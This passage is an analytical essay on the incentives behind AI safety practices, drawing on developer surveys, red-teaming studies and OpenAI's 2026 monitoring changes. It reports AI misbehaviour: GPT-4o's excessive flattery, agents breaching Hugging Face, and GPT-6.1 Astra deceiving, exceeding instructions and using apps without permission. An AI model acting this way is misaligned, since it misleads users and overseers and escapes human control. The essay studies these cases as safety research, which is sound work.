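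Users can even reward a model's faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users complained within days, so demand helped correct the problem, but only because the flattery had become absurd, and slightly milder flattery might have stayed.

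Companies may also adopt a method for appearances. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues that RLHF and red teaming help AI companies present their innovation as safe and socially responsible, although neither can find every safety problem. A method that works well could also improve a company's image, so this argument is a reason to check the company's results rather than dismiss its methods.

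The argument that "alignment is part of capability" is therefore a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that paying customers would discover and resent, but a much weaker reason to expect them to look for a fault that stays hidden until a system is very powerful.

### What developers outside the largest laboratories do

Few engineers outside the AI companies seem to run RLHF themselves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied AI agents that organisations had put into use or on trial. Of the 20 teams interviewed between April and November 2025, 14 used models as supplied, and only one used models trained with reinforcement learning for its own purpose. The others get the benefit of RLHF by renting a model whose maker has already applied it, whatever they think of alignment research.

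The safeguards these teams add themselves mostly limit what an agent can do. Pan and colleagues also ran an online survey, which produced usable answers about 86 such systems. Among those who answered the relevant question, 68 per cent let their agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. Only 31 people answered the question about checking the agent's work, and 74 per cent of them relied on people to do it. Interviewees described agents that could read a company's systems but not change them, agents that worked in an isolated copy first, and agents with the same permissions as the employee using them.

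Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same protections, and a safety researcher would approve of most of them, but the teams wanted reliability. When asked for their top priority in development, 38 per cent chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent chose governance. Interviewees also put quality ahead of security, although 69 per cent of the surveyed agents handled confidential data.

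Pan and colleagues conclude that these organisations deliberately give up some capability in return for control. This is evidence that engineers will adopt safeguards that make an agent slower and less independent if they would have to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

Testing is less systematic. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring, or trying different versions on different users. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 19 people who worked on language-model products, held between February and May 2025. Some relied on "vibe checks", trying the product and judging the answers by feel. Others collected plenty of results but couldn't act on them because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the documents the system had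 looked up, or the model.

Van der Maden and colleagues regard informal checks as a necessary response to unpredictable models rather than bad practice. That seems fair for judging whether a children's story is engaging, but such checks are less reassuring when failures are rare. If a product does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, a person who tries it 50 times has about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it.

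More formal tests can also miss risks. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or evaluate red-teaming datasets. They found that the practitioners' idea of risk tended to leave out who was using a model and in what setting. For example, a question about drug doses may be harmless when a nurse asks it but alarming when a suicidal teenager does.

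Surveys can make safety practice look more common than it is. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) reports on a survey of product managers, who decide what a team builds. About 80 per cent had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, but taking one training course was enough to count. Courses were among the most common practices, at 42.6 per cent, and 38.3 per cent of the managers had asked about the limitations of their data or model.

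None of these samples is representative. Pan and colleagues, for instance, recruited largely through their own networks and events linked to Berkeley. The two interview studies with known dates took place in 2025, and teams may have given their agents more freedom as models improved in 2026.

### Safeguards that bring no visible gain

Thorough testing for rare harms has nearly the opposite incentives to RLHF. It takes skilled people and delays the launch, and if the testers find nothing, the product is no better. In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI work less priority than other AI development. Managers often resisted the people who argued for it when it would cost money or postpone a launch. Some of these people had time only for superficial bias tests, and startups had the most difficulty. Many wanted to do the work, so their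 own doubts were not holding them back.

A serious incident can change a company's incentives. Customers see little benefit when an AI company monitors how its own staff use its models, but OpenAI greatly strengthened this monitoring after its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from that August, describes expanding existing monitoring, so the company already had the method. It cites the breach and early signs that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities.

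By November OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also temporarily paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and wanted other laboratories to adopt the same rules. This request suggests that the rules don't improve a company's product, because rivals usually copy improvements without being asked.

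### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Alignment tests led OpenAI to drop a major release, the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October 2026. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

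The model's fault was closely related to its main improvement. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. When a persistent agent finds one route blocked, it tries others that it may not have permission to use.

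OpenAI withheld the defective product because of its own tests, before any customer had used it, and gave up a gain in ability to do so. The decision was therefore not a response to customer complaints. A practitioner who thinks that alignment is part of capability could still cite the case as support, since nobody wants to buy an agent that lies about its work. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment, when only staff can use a model.

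It is hard to tell how much of this was conviction. Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of new pressure on the industry. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and approve access customer by customer. The decision was also easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. A company that had fallen behind and had nothing else to release would find the same decision much harder.

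### Why the reason for adoption matters

Suppose a team requires a person to approve everything its agent does. The team could have several reasons, and each would stop applying in different circumstances:

| Why the team requires approval | When it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch expensive mistakes | Reviewers hardly ever find one |
| The company has a rule | Managers drop the rule or stop checking |
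| Customers ask for it | Customers prefer a faster, cheaper agent |
| The law demands it | Regulators stop enforcing the law |
| The engineers think agents could become dangerous | They change their minds or leave |

Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' study seem to use human review for the first reason. As agents become more capable, reviewers will find fewer mistakes and their salaries will be harder to justify, so this reason could fail just when a safety researcher would want the closest supervision. Pan and colleagues think human review may last anyway, as a deliberate design principle.

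Rules and customer demand can lead engineers to adopt a practice they don't believe in. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest four ways to persuade a company to support responsible AI work: make the work easier, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who want it, or cite the law. Some teams took explaining their models' decisions seriously only after they saw customers asking for it. European practitioners often first heard about responsible AI through the EU's data protection law.

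People who follow a rule without understanding it may follow it badly. In one of the reviewed studies, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then used the results to justify their model. According to the interviews in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026), teams adopted guidelines for the Act more easily when developers thought the guidelines made their existing habits explicit than when they saw them as one more rulebook. A good existing relationship between developers and compliance staff mattered more than working in a heavily regulated industry, which did not automatically help.

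### What doubt changes

No survey seems to have asked the same developers how dangerous they think AI is and which safeguards they use, so the effect of doubt has to be inferred. Doubt about the danger probably changes which methods engineers choose more than it slows adoption overall. An engineer who thinks power-seeking AI is science fiction will still restrict what her agent can delete, because an agent can wipe a database by mistake. She is less likely to spend money on a method that only protects against systems nobody has built. Conference reviewers similarly prefer gains they can measure.

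Doubt can delay a method that needs years of research before it is useful. If Christiano and colleagues had shared the general view that human feedback was too expensive, RLHF would presumably have arrived later, though Christiano thinks somebody would have developed it eventually. Christiano and colleagues only had to show other engineers that the method worked at a reasonable price, not persuade them that misaligned AI was a serious danger. Researchers working on how to monitor AI agents may be able to do the same, since ordinary companies already want reliable agents.

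Tests for hidden misalignment are harder to spread this way, because they may never improve a product. This hardly matters at a firm that rents a model to answer customers' emails, but at a frontier company a few managers decide whether to pay for such tests and whether to delay a release when a model fails them. Customers are unlikely to ask for a test they have never heard of, so these managers' doubts matter far more than those of the many engineers elsewhere.
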